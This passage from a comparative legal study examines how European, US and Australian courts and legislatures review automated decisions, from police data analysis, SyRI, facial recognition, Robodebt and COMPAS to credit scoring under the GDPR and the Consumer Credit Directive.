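Severity depends partly on the data, and rises with the amount of data, how private it is and how many people in it gave the police no cause to look at them. Hesse's platform automatically took in data from a case management system that included witnesses, people who had filed complaints and people involved in traffic accidents. The Hessian interior ministry told the court that nobody in that system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because being recorded there made a person involved. Data from phone masts could add far more names, since a single query produced around 100,000 pieces of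 data.

The severity of an intrusion also depends on the method. Looking up a known name is mild. Searching for statistical patterns when there is no suspect is much more severe, as is having software rate how dangerous someone is. The court also considered software more intrusive the larger its margin of error, the more likely it is to discriminate, and the harder it is to check how it reached its results. It considered the intrusion somewhat less severe when the software takes only seconds and nothing further happens to people whose data produce no match.

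The court matched three levels of severity with three levels of justification:

| What the law lets the software do | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Build detailed profiles of people, or otherwise intrude seriously | An identifiable danger to an especially weighty interest, such as life or liberty |
| Intrude less seriously, because the law limits data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or the protection of an especially weighty interest |
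| Find no more than officers could find slowly by hand, or only identify dangerous places | Compliance with the purpose limits on the data may be enough |

Hesse and Hamburg placed almost no limits on data or methods, so their laws needed the strictest justification. Both laws allowed precautionary analysis before any identifiable danger existed, and neither met that standard. The court declared Hamburg's provision void but let Hesse keep using its own until the end of September 2023 at the latest, under conditions that included a written explanation in every case.

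The two states had argued that their police did not use all the powers the laws gave them and that the technology could not yet do everything the laws allowed. The court held that severity depends on what a law permits, so Hamburg lost a power it had never exercised. One reason to judge a law by what it permits, rather than by how police currently use it, is that police can change their practice or install a new version of the software without anyone outside noticing. The people in the databases would usually not know that the police had analysed their data, so they could not bring a fresh challenge after such a change.

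Under the ruling, legislators can either let police use powerful software only against identifiable dangers or allow earlier use with tighter limits written into the statute. If they allow earlier use, they must expressly exclude self-learning systems. The EU's Court of Justice had observed in a case on airline passenger data that the results of such systems are especially hard to scrutinise.

### A model the court could not inspect

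The German judges could work from the text of the law, but the Dutch case concerned a model that nobody outside the government had seen. SyRI linked records from the tax authority, municipalities, benefit agencies and other public bodies, covering 17 broad categories of data. According to the state, its model assigned points for each risk indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential hit. One example of an indicator in the legislative history was having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. Analysts at an inspectorate checked the potential hits for false positives. The participating bodies could use risk reports on the remaining people for up to 20 months, and the law did not require anyone to tell those people.

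The claimants in the SyRI case, among them privacy organisations, described the system as a dragnet that used self-learning software, while the state described it as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts. The state refused to disclose the model or its indicators, saying that people would adjust their behaviour to avoid detection. The Hague District Court found that it could not check the state's description. It assumed in the state's favour that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it.

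The state lost at the balancing stage because of this secrecy. It said that an inspectorate had validated the model and that the indicators had worked in practice, but the court could not verify either claim. Nor could the court tell whether the indicators pointed to fraud or whether some were proxies for a low income or an immigrant background. Such proxies were a real concern because the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. A person who did learn of a risk report would have had no way to contest it.

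The state argued that its analysts were a safeguard, but the court found them insufficient because the way they made the final selection was also secret. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all its data. Each public body assessed only its own files, and the board that advised on projects consisted of organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

In the SyRI case, the court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, and it weighed that effect when assessing proportionality. It therefore did not need to decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. This meant that SyRI's makers could not avoid review by arguing that the system only selected cases for others to investigate.

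The court held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the Convention, although it did not find that SyRI had discriminated or had wrongly flagged anyone. The lack of proven harm would be a strong objection to the ruling if the claimants had been free to examine the model and had found nothing, but the state held all the evidence and did not disclose it. If claimants had to prove errors in a model they could not see, a government could protect any system from review by keeping it secret.

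The worry about people gaming the system is reasonable, and the ruling allows for it. The court required insight into the model "or at least" other legal safeguards to compensate for its absence. For instance, an independent body might test the indicators in confidence and publish the error rates. The court also accepted that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself, and distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which agencies had exchanged limited data and justified their profiles with objective criteria.

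### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police used facial recognition software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, who lives in Cardiff, challenged its use in a city street on 21 December 2017 and at an arena on 27 March 2018. Unlike the Dutch state, which claimed to know how well its model worked, the police did not know whether their software was biased and had not properly tried to find out.

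The police won on the question of balancing. The lower court had noted that the police used the software openly and for a limited time, and that nobody was wrongly arrested. The first operation led to two arrests, and the second identified a person who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. Bridges was not on a watchlist, and the software discarded his data almost instantly.

In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), Bridges's lawyers argued that the lower court should have counted everyone who passed the cameras. The Court of Appeal replied that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because others experience it too, since balancing "is not a question of simple multiplication".

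This is hard to reconcile with the German ruling, which treats the number of people affected as one measure of severity. It is also doubtful as a general principle. A tax of one penny is trivial to each person who pays it, but the total revenue can be substantial. The two courts may disagree less than they seem to, however. The British judges accepted that it may be right to count everyone when someone challenges a general policy or a statute, whereas Bridges had complained about two particular operations. The welfare example also differs because each of the 20,000 people is flagged for investigation, which affects them more than walking past a camera would.

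Bridges won his appeal on other grounds. The intrusion was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 also requires, because the rules gave the police too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. A system's use can therefore be unlawful even if it is proportionate on a particular day.

### Why a human check did not excuse untested bias

Bridges also relied on the public sector equality duty, a statutory obligation on British authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. He argued that the police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not claim that it was.

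The lower court was reassured that at least two people, including a police officer, had to decide to act on the software's match before officers stopped anyone. It called this a failsafe. The Court of Appeal gave three reasons why this did not satisfy the duty. The duty concerns the process an authority follows, whatever the outcome. People also make mistakes in recognising faces, which is why judges warn juries about identification evidence. And the police could not learn from the check whether their software was biased.

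The last reason matters most for automated systems in general. An officer who reviews each alert may reject many false matches. But if the software produces more false matches for one group, members of that group still come under scrutiny more often. The officer cannot notice the difference because they never see the people who passed without an alert.

A police constable had tried to settle the matter by reviewing 290 alerts, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. Of the 188 alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of the 102 for women. Many of the false alerts for women were matches with just two people on the watchlist, whose generic features resembled many other faces. People he classed as "white north European" accounted for 98.5% of the false alerts and almost the same share of the correct ones. He concluded that he had seen no bias.

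The judges explained that he had the wrong figures, because to compare error rates he needed to know how many people of each group had passed the cameras. His percentages imply that about three of the 208 false alerts were for non-white people. If 1,000 non-white people had walked past, their false alert rate was three in 1,000, and if 10,000 had, it was ten times lower. Depending on that number, the software might have been worse or better for minorities.

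Nobody could recover that number because the police deleted the data of people who did not match, to protect their privacy. The court acknowledged the difficulty but held that the software still needed testing. A safeguard for one right can destroy the evidence an authority needs to protect another, so testing has to be done separately, for example with volunteers whose details the testers know. The Law Gazette reported that the police had breached the duty before, during and after the two operations.

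British and Dutch judges considered missing evidence at different stages. The court in The Hague counted the uncertainty against the state when it weighed proportionality, and the legislation failed that test. In Bridges's case, the uncertainty did not affect the balancing, but the police breached a separate duty to investigate whether their software was biased. The Dutch approach gives stronger protection, but the British duty applies even when a system affects each person only slightly. It also requires only reasonable steps, so a police force can comply without proving that its software is free of bias.

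### How much courts defer to governments

The outcome of a proportionality challenge can depend on how much the court defers to the government. In Bank Mellat's case, all nine judges accepted the same test, but they split five to four on the result because they disagreed about how closely to examine the Treasury's reasons.

How much a court defers depends partly on its place in the legal system. The European Court of Human Rights allows national authorities a "margin of appreciation", a range of choices it will not interfere with. Lord Reed noted that this does not apply in the same way to national judges, who are better placed to assess conditions in their own country. Appeal courts also defer to lower courts. Bridges's lawyers accepted that the Court of Appeal could not simply reweigh the evidence and had to ask whether the lower court's assessment was wrong.

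How strictly judges review a restriction also depends on its subject. They examine limits on personal liberty more strictly than limits on trade, and in public health cases they have accepted bans supported by fairly weak evidence. Preventing fraud involves budgets and priorities that voters entrust to governments, which is a reason for judges to show restraint.

The Hague District Court gave the legislature some latitude on whether the Netherlands needed a system like SyRI, but reviewed in full whether the legislation satisfied Article 8. This division seems sensible. Elected politicians are better placed than judges to decide how much to spend on fighting fraud, but they are no better placed to decide whether a secret indicator predicts fraud unless they have seen the evidence.

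Courts defer to government because somebody with better information has already weighed the benefits and harms. Often nobody in government has done so, which leaves courts no judgment to defer to. The Dutch legislation gave no insight into how SyRI's model was validated, and South Wales Police had not obtained the information that would have revealed a bias in its software.

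## When public decisions may not be left to a machine

Some courts and legislatures require an official to take part in an automated system's decisions or be ready to redo them. They may do so because the software makes too many errors, because nobody is accountable for its results, or because a statute requires judgment that they think only a person can exercise. The reason affects when the official has to act. Frequent errors call for a check before a decision takes effect, while a government that mainly wants to give people a hearing may wait for a complaint.

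### Wrong matches among airline passengers

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send a government office, called a passenger information unit, booking data on everyone who flies into or out of the EU. The data include each passenger's itinerary, means of payment and baggage. Software checks the data against databases of wanted people and against criteria that describe how people involved in terrorism or serious crime tend to travel. If it finds a match, an official in the unit must review the case individually before passing it to the police or another authority.

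A Belgian association, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of these rules in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the court called the intrusion "undeniably serious" because the system continuously assesses all passengers, whether or not anyone suspects them. It upheld the directive, but only by reading it narrowly. For example, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states may not keep every passenger's data for five years. After six months, they may keep data only on passengers for whom there is objective evidence of a risk.

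According to European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, which the Court cited, individual review showed that at least five out of six people the software had identified were incorrect matches. The Court held that so many false positives limited the system's suitability but did not destroy it, because the software had also found some passengers who did present a risk. It added, however, that suitability "essentially depends" on the officials' check working properly. Without that check, the system might have failed the suitability test, a step of proportionality review that governments rarely lose.

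This figure counts a match as an error if officials rejected it. It does not measure how many of the remaining passengers had really done anything, or how many offenders the software missed. An office that confirmed every match without looking would have reported no errors. The high share of rejected matches therefore reflects poorly on the software, but it is also some evidence that the reviewers checked the matches.

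The Court held that officials must review every match and may pass on only those that give rise to a reasonable suspicion. Member states must give them clear and objective criteria for this review, and the unit must keep records of both the automated processing and the review. The police may not base a decision that significantly affects someone on the software's result alone, and where the reviewer disagrees with the software, the reviewer's result prevails. Passengers must be able to understand how the program's criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If they do, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applies them. The passengers must be able to do so too, unless state security is at stake.

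The Court also expects reviewers to remove discriminatory results. That is optimistic because, as the British judges explained in the South Wales case, someone who sees only the alerts cannot tell whether the software singles out one group. The judgment partly makes up for this by giving the unit's data protection officer access to all the criteria and databases and letting the national supervisory authority investigate them.

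### Criteria that change on their own

The directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. The Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". It also reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program picked a passenger, the official cannot check the reasons and the passenger cannot contest them in court.

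These two reasons do not cover quite the same systems. Suppose engineers train a large neural network on past cases, an official approves it, and nobody alters it afterwards. Its criteria no longer change, so the word "pre-determined" might not exclude it. But the official reviewing a match may understand it no better than if it changed every night, so freezing the model does not meet an objection based on opacity. The Court did not have to decide this question, but it insisted that reviewers and judges be able to examine the criteria, which suggests that a frozen model they could not understand would fail too.

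### The French conditions

France started from a more permissive position but reached a similar rule on self-revising software. Its 1978 law had prohibited administrative decisions based solely on profiling. In 2018 Parliament allowed authorities to take individual decisions by algorithm alone, and senators asked the Constitutional Council to strike down the provision. They argued that an authority deciding this way gives up its power to assess individual situations, and that with self-learning software it would not even know which rules it was applying.

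In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the judges upheld the law. They reasoned that the software merely applies rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, so the authority has not handed over its power to make rules. They then noted three conditions:

- **Disclosure.** The decision must state that an algorithm produced it, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features to the person on request. If it cannot do so without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not rely on that algorithm alone.
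- **Review.** The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which then has to decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm. A court can review the result and may demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- **No sensitive data.** The algorithm may not process data on matters such as health, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions.

The authority must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it handled their case. The Council therefore concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the authority controls and validates the changes. According to an explanatory note to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the duty to explain was meant to stop authorities from making automated decisions with algorithms they no longer control and cannot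 explain, such as deep learning.

Under these conditions, France does not require a person to take part before the decision, but it guarantees human review on request. The duty to mention the algorithm is meant to ensure that people know they can ask for this review. The scheme covers important matters. Lanna (2026), in *France*, lists family allowances, unemployment benefits and university places among the areas in which French authorities use algorithms, most of which they designed themselves.

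An authority can avoid the conditions on decisions made solely by a machine by saying that an official took part. In a report on algorithms in public services, the Défenseur des droits (2024), France's independent rights ombudsman, questions how much humans are really involved in decisions that authorities describe as only "partially automated". Complaints about Affelnet, which allocates school places, suggested to the ombudsman that problems might be systemic. French law therefore has the same difficulty as Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

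### The Italian teachers

In 2016 the Italian education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to schools. It sent some of them to provinces far from home even though there were vacancies in the provinces they had requested. Nobody would tell them how it worked. The regional administrative court in Rome, TAR Lazio, sided with the teachers, holding that software may assist an administrative procedure but may not replace it. In a ruling on the same transfers, TAR Lazio's *Sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), the judges linked the objection to the constitutional right of defence. If a decision comes without reasons, neither the person affected nor the court reviewing the decision can follow the authority's reasoning.

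Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), agreed that the teachers had been wronged but rejected the hostility to software. The court wrote in *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) that authorities should in principle be encouraged to automate procedures like this one, which apply objective criteria to very large numbers of requests, because automation is faster and excludes interference by negligent or malicious officials. The judges did not regard software as neutral, however, since people choose the data and criteria. The ministry lost this part of its appeal because the algorithm was still unknown.

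AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* summarises the three principles the Council laid down. Knowability gives people the right to learn that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. Non-exclusivity means a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may not rest on the automated process alone. Non-discrimination requires the authority to use appropriate mathematical or statistical methods so that the system does not treat people unfairly.

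The Council set a demanding standard for knowability. An authority has to disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, which data it treats as relevant and what priorities it follows, and has to translate the formula into the legal rule behind it. Commercial secrecy is no defence, because a company that supplies tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency this requires. The Italian judges dealt with secrecy more directly than the court in The Hague, which weighed SyRI's secrecy as one factor among several.

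The requirements of non-exclusivity are less clear. The Council based the principle on Article 22 of the GDPR and on accountability, which means that an identifiable body must always be able to verify whether the result is logical and lawful. But a ministry may be able to verify a hundred thousand transfers without ever checking one. Chambers' *Administrative Regional Court of Campania, Naples, Sec. III, November 14, 2022*, a summary of a later judgment, describes a still weaker requirement, in which the judge guarantees non-exclusivity by confirming or rejecting the automatic decision. If a lawsuit is enough, the principle adds little, because people could already challenge administrative decisions in court.

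Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) explain in *Italy* that the country's 2023 public procurement code encourages contracting authorities to automate the evaluation of tenders, within limits that reflect earlier court rulings. A general law on AI followed in September 2025. Under that law, authorities are to use AI to work faster and better and to keep that use traceable, while human officials remain responsible for decisions.

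### Why German law excludes discretion

The Council of State saw no reason to confine algorithms to decisions in which the law dictates the result, but German law imposes this limit. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

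An authority has discretion when, by law, it "may" act. If a restaurant's kitchen is dirty, for instance, officials may be free to order a clean-up, impose conditions or close the restaurant. A margin of assessment concerns the facts, as when examiners judge how good an essay is and courts largely accept their view. An authority has neither when, by law, it "must" grant something to anyone who meets fixed requirements. Online vehicle registration works this way, and German road traffic law allows software to handle it.

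The exclusion follows from what German law expects of an official with discretion. The official must use it for the purpose for which the legislature granted it, and an authority that never considers its options acts unlawfully even if the outcome is defensible. Legislatures grant discretion because they cannot list in advance every circumstance that might matter, whereas conventional software applies criteria set in advance. An official with discretion must also consider whether a measure is proportionate in the individual case. Before closing the restaurant, the official has to ask whether a clean-up order would be enough. If software automatically ordered closure at a certain hygiene score, nobody would ask that question about this particular kitchen.

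One can object that officials rarely decide a case afresh, since ministries issue guidelines on how to use discretion and most files receive the standard treatment. It is hard to see why software should not apply those guidelines to ordinary files. An official, however, must be prepared to depart from the guidelines in an unusual case. That is a reason to send unusual cases to a person, but it does not obviously rule out software for ordinary ones.

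German tax and social security law nearly accept this objection. They allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case. Taxpayers can give such a reason by writing in the tax return's free-text field for special circumstances. This brings an official into the case before the assessment, without the taxpayer having to appeal afterwards.

### Fair procedure in the United States

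American federal courts have no general proportionality test for government measures. The Constitution does forbid the government to take away life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and property includes a benefit to which a statute entitles someone. The leading case on what process is due, *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), concerned George Eldridge, whose disability benefits the authorities had stopped on the basis of medical reports and a questionnaire. He argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

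1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and effort that additional safeguards would involve.

Eldridge lost because the Court thought that disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, that medical reports were fairly reliable evidence, and that a later hearing with back pay would repair most errors.

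This resembles balancing, but it concerns only how carefully the government must apply its measure, not whether the measure itself is justified. It roughly compares the harm a safeguard would prevent with what the safeguard costs. Suppose a state cuts the care budgets of 4,000 people, and a clear explanation with a chance to object would prevent 200 wrongful cuts of $8,000 each. The safeguard would prevent $1.6 million in harm, so it is worth having if it costs $400,000. If it prevented only ten wrongful cuts, it would prevent $80,000 in harm, which is less than it costs. Judges do not calculate like this, and losing a carer is not just a loss of money, but the example shows why the error rate matters so much.

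A federal court in Idaho considered such cuts in *K.W. v Armstrong*. Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. An assessor meets each person and records their needs, and a formula converts this record into an annual budget. After the state introduced a new formula in 2011, many budgets fell sharply, and the notices did not explain why. The case eventually covered about 4,000 people.

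All three factors favoured them. Their interest was stronger than Eldridge's, because someone who loses daily care cannot wait for back pay. The risk of error was high. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho lawyers brought the case, the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had collected because they contained errors, and built the formula on the rest. An explanation of the budget would have let people spot mistakes. The government has no legitimate interest in saving money by giving people less than they are entitled to. In 2016 the court held that the formula deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily and violated due process. It told the state to repair and regularly test the formula, and to give people a realistic way to challenge the result.

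The court's remedy addressed the formula and the appeal, and did not require an official to set the budgets. Assessors already met everyone but had no say over the calculation. Meaningful human involvement would have required someone with authority over the amount. The remedy probably helped more people than requiring an assessor's signature would have.

### A risk score at a sentencing

Almost everyone expects a person to decide criminal sentences. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide how far that person may rely on software. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges arising from a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, rated him a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years. Loomis objected that the program based his rating on data about groups, that it took account of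 his sex, and that he could not examine it because its maker treated its workings as a trade secret.

The court rejected the challenge. Loomis could check his answers to the questionnaire and the public records that fed into the score, and the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that in future cases judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat it as the decisive factor. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the method is secret, that it rests on group data, that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have questioned whether it rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high-risk.

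The ruling relies heavily on the judge's independence. A sentencing judge who has read "high risk" cannot forget it, and can seldom say what the sentence would have been otherwise. Even with a written warning that a score may be unreliable, the judge does not know how far to discount it. The court was right that a judge who has seen a score can still reach a defensible sentence, but the limits it set are hard to enforce because an appeal court sees only the reasons the judge gives.

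Other legal systems are stricter on this point. Italy's AI law leaves to the judge every decision on interpreting the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. Galetta and D'Ancona report that it limits AI in the courts to organising services, simplifying judicial work and performing ancillary administrative tasks. This seems to rule out using a risk score at sentencing. *Case 3 Irrational Recruitment System* (2026), a comparative study of an invented dispute over a public job, finds that an Austrian administrative court may not simply adopt an algorithm's result. The court must set out the facts, assess the evidence itself and give its own reasons. If it cannot explain why a higher-ranked candidate fared worse than his competitors, it must declare the decision unlawful.

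### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare. Benefits depended on people's earnings each fortnight, but tax office records showed what employers had paid them over a whole year or a longer stretch of work. Software spread that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what people had declared.

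A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, when she receives benefits and truthfully declares no income. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and so create a debt even though her declaration was correct. She could avoid the debt only by producing payslips or bank statements, sometimes from several years earlier.

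Before Robodebt, officials generally treated a discrepancy between the two sets of records as a reason to investigate, and they could ask the employer for details. Robodebt removed most of that work. The department sent letters asking people to explain the discrepancy online, and if they did not answer or could not prove their earnings, it used the average. The number of cases it opened rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

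The scheme lacked a legal basis. The government could recover a debt only if it had actually overpaid someone, and an annual average is no evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The government conceded this in November 2019 in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and the Federal Court declared her debt invalid. Australian social security law expressly lets computer programs make decisions on behalf of the department's head, so automation itself was not the legal flaw. It would have been just as unlawful for an official to average the income by hand and demand the money, although an official who telephoned the employer would often have discovered that there was no debt.

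In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a Robodebt settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government had agreed to repay the money, cancel the remaining debts and add A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

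The commission's report of July 2023 recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government, with a clear route to review, explanations in plain language, and rules and algorithms open to independent experts. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on such a framework in November 2024. Narrower amendments to the Privacy Act, which Parliament passed in 2024, are due to take effect on 10 December 2026. They will require government agencies and larger companies to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make or substantially help to make. The amendments do not give anyone a right to a human decision, and the woman in the example would not have learned from a privacy policy that her debt was based on an average.

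### Equal treatment and the unusual case

The best argument for leaving decisions to software is that it treats everyone alike. Suppose two officials each consider 100 similar requests for hardship payments, and one grants 70 while the other grants 40. For about 30 of the stricter official's applicants, the outcome depended on who read the file. A fixed rule removes that variation, along with favouritism and bribery. Italian courts have accepted this argument for public service examinations. Galetta and D'Ancona cite a 2019 ruling in which the Council of State approved the automated marking of answer sheets because it leaves no room for evaluation and protects candidates' anonymity.

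But a consistent rule treats people equally only if it accounts for the relevant facts. Another Australian might also have earned A$26,000 in the year, but in steady fortnightly pay. Averaging would have treated her the same as the woman who worked for six months, although the law entitled them to different benefits. Errors made by many officials also tend to vary, so some people escape them, whereas a wrong rule in software affects everyone it covers, as happened with Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud.

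Defenders of discretion reply that a person can respond to facts nobody foresaw. That argument was more persuasive when software could read only the boxes on a form. Current language models can read a letter about a dying parent or a bankrupt employer and take it into account, so it is no longer safe to assume that only a person can notice unusual circumstances. The argument from responsibility remains more persuasive. The Council of State wanted a body that can verify the decision and answer for it, and a court can question an official about her reasons and hold the authority she works for to them. A model may supply a fluent explanation, but an official still has to adopt it.

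Officials can be responsible for decisions without reading every file. For decisions that the law fully determines, such as registering a car, a reliable program with human review on request is likely to be fairer than a group of clerks. For discretionary decisions, the German tax return offers a workable compromise, since software handles ordinary cases and a taxpayer can ask for an official before the decision is made.

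That compromise only works if people who don't respond come to no harm. Robodebt also gave people a chance to explain, but those who did not reply, perhaps because they had moved house or no longer had their payslips, ended up with a debt. In the airline passenger system, a match goes no further unless an official confirms it, and the passenger does not have to do anything. Where a system's mistakes can deprive people of their income or liberty, the authority should have to bring in an official, because the people who most need one are often the least able to ask.

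## What a lender must justify before automating

Statutes require a private bank to justify both the data it uses about an applicant and its choice to let software decide alone, though the bank seldom has to defend its software under a constitution. EU law applies a version of proportionality review to both. The limits on data have become stricter since 2023, but lawyers still dispute what a bank must show before it leaves a decision to software.

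### How long an insolvency may count

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. On the same day, it decided a second dispute involving SCHUFA (joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22). German courts had released two people, identified as UF and AB, from their remaining debts after insolvency. The courts publish such discharges on an official website and delete the notices after six months. SCHUFA copied the notices and kept them for three years, as its trade association's code of conduct allowed. It refused to erase them earlier, and Hesse's data protection commissioner found nothing unlawful in that.

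SCHUFA relied on its legitimate interest, so the Court applied the GDPR's three conditions: a legitimate interest, necessity and balancing. The Court accepted that lenders have an interest in knowing who is likely to repay, especially since EU law obliges them to check. It questioned whether SCHUFA needed to copy every discharge in advance while the official notice was still online, but left the question of necessity to the court in Wiesbaden.

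The Court itself weighed the competing interests for the period after six months. A discharge is meant to let people take part in economic life again, and a record that counts against them for years undermines that purpose. The German legislature had decided that after six months the debtor's interests outweigh the public's interest in knowing. A credit agency could not weigh those interests differently in its own favour, and an industry code could not authorise it to. SCHUFA had already cut its period to six months in March 2023, shortly after the Court's Advocate General recommended this outcome.

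A necessity test alone would probably not have helped UF and AB. If past insolvency predicts default, three years of records serve lenders better than six months, and no shorter period works "as well". The Court accepted less accurate predictions so that insolvent people could have a fresh start. Lenders who cannot see an old insolvency may lose more money and charge other borrowers for it, but the legislature had accepted much the same cost when it let insolvent people out of their debts.

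In December 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice declined to extend this reasoning to ordinary unpaid bills (case I ZR 97/25). SCHUFA had kept records of a man's three overdue debts after he settled them. The appeal court in Cologne had sided with him because the public register of debtors deletes an entry once the debtor proves payment. The Federal Court of Justice disagreed because SCHUFA had received the records from its business partners rather than copying them from the register. Agencies may therefore use standard storage periods, including those in an approved code of conduct, if these balance the interests fairly and leave room for unusual cases. The German code sets three years, or 18 months for people who pay quickly and have no other negative entries.

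Where SCHUFA got a record matters to a court, even if it makes little difference to a refused applicant, because a legislature had already balanced the competing interests in the insolvency case but not in the other. The German government proposed further legislation of this kind in February 2024. Its bill would have replaced the scoring provision that the Wiesbaden court doubted and barred the use of a person's name, address, bank account payments or social network data in scores. The bill lapsed after the early election of February 2025.

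### The data a lender may use

The EU legislature wrote a proportionality test into the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which has applied since 20 November 2026. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Consumer credits* (2023), the directive covers consumer loans of up to €100,000, now including those below €200 and "buy now, pay later" purchases. Lenders must assess whether the consumer can repay. Under Article 18(3), they must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This information must be "necessary and proportionate" to the nature, duration, value and risks of the credit.

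How much information a lender may ask for therefore depends on the loan. For the €5,000 loan, the bank can clearly ask about pay, rent and existing debts, and could perhaps justify asking for a few months of bank statements. A shop that lets someone pay for €150 headphones in three instalments would struggle to justify asking for the same statements. This resembles scaled regulation, except that it scales with the size of the loan rather than the lender, and it benefits the consumer. The lender must also ask for enough information, because the directive lets it lend only if the assessment indicates that the consumer will probably repay.

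Article 18(3) bars lenders from using social networks as a source of data, and from using the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin. In an ordinary proportionality review, a bank could argue that an applicant's posts predict default so well that the benefit outweighs the intrusion. Under Article 18(3), the bank may not use the posts even if this is true.

Other unusual data fall under the general wording. If a bank finds that people who apply at three in the morning default more often, the hour would pass a suitability test, but it is hard to call that a financial or economic circumstance. The bank might reply that the hour is evidence of one, and courts will have to decide whether that is enough. The rule is also harder to apply when a lender buys a score, because the lender may not know which data the agency used.

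A directive binds member states, which had to pass laws implementing this one by 20 November 2025. France did so by ordinance that September. If a state is late, a consumer usually cannot invoke the directive against a private lender. The Court of Justice held this in *Faccini Dori* (1994), in which a woman tried to cancel an English course under a directive that Italy had not yet implemented. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation. The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly without national implementing laws, and it limits every firm to data that are necessary for its purpose.

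### When automation is "necessary" for a contract

Even if a bank holds its data lawfully, it still needs one of the three exceptions in Article 22 before its software may refuse a loan without human involvement. The natural choice for a lender is the exception for decisions "necessary" for entering into or performing a contract.

The wording allows two readings. Grammatically, "the decision" has to be necessary, and a bank cannot lend without deciding whether to lend. On this reading, almost every automated credit decision qualifies, and the prohibition would barely affect refusals of online credit, which the preamble gives as an example. On the other reading, "the decision" means the solely automated decision described in the article's first paragraph, so the bank has to show why it needs the automation. The EU's data protection authorities took the second view in 2017. They wrote that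 automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, but accepted it where the volume of cases makes routine human involvement impractical, as in a first sift of tens of thousands of job applications.

The Court of Justice has since read "necessary" strictly in a related rule, which lets firms process data for the performance of a contract. In a 2023 case about Meta's use of its users' data, it held that the processing must be "objectively indispensable" for a purpose integral to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. In January 2025 it applied this test to a French seller of rail tickets that required online customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The seller could have used a neutral greeting. Neither case was about automated decisions, but it would be odd if a bank needed a weaker justification to let software refuse a loan than a ticket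 seller needs to ask for a customer's title.

If indispensability were taken literally, though, the exception would never apply, because bank staff decided on loans long before there were computers. It is more sensible to compare automation with what staff could do at a realistic cost. Suppose an online bank receives 1,000 applications a day, its software would refuse 300 of them, and an employee who costs €30 an hour needs 20 minutes for each file.

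| What staff examine | Hours a day | Cost per application received |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | 333 | €10 |
| Only proposed refusals | 100 | €3 |

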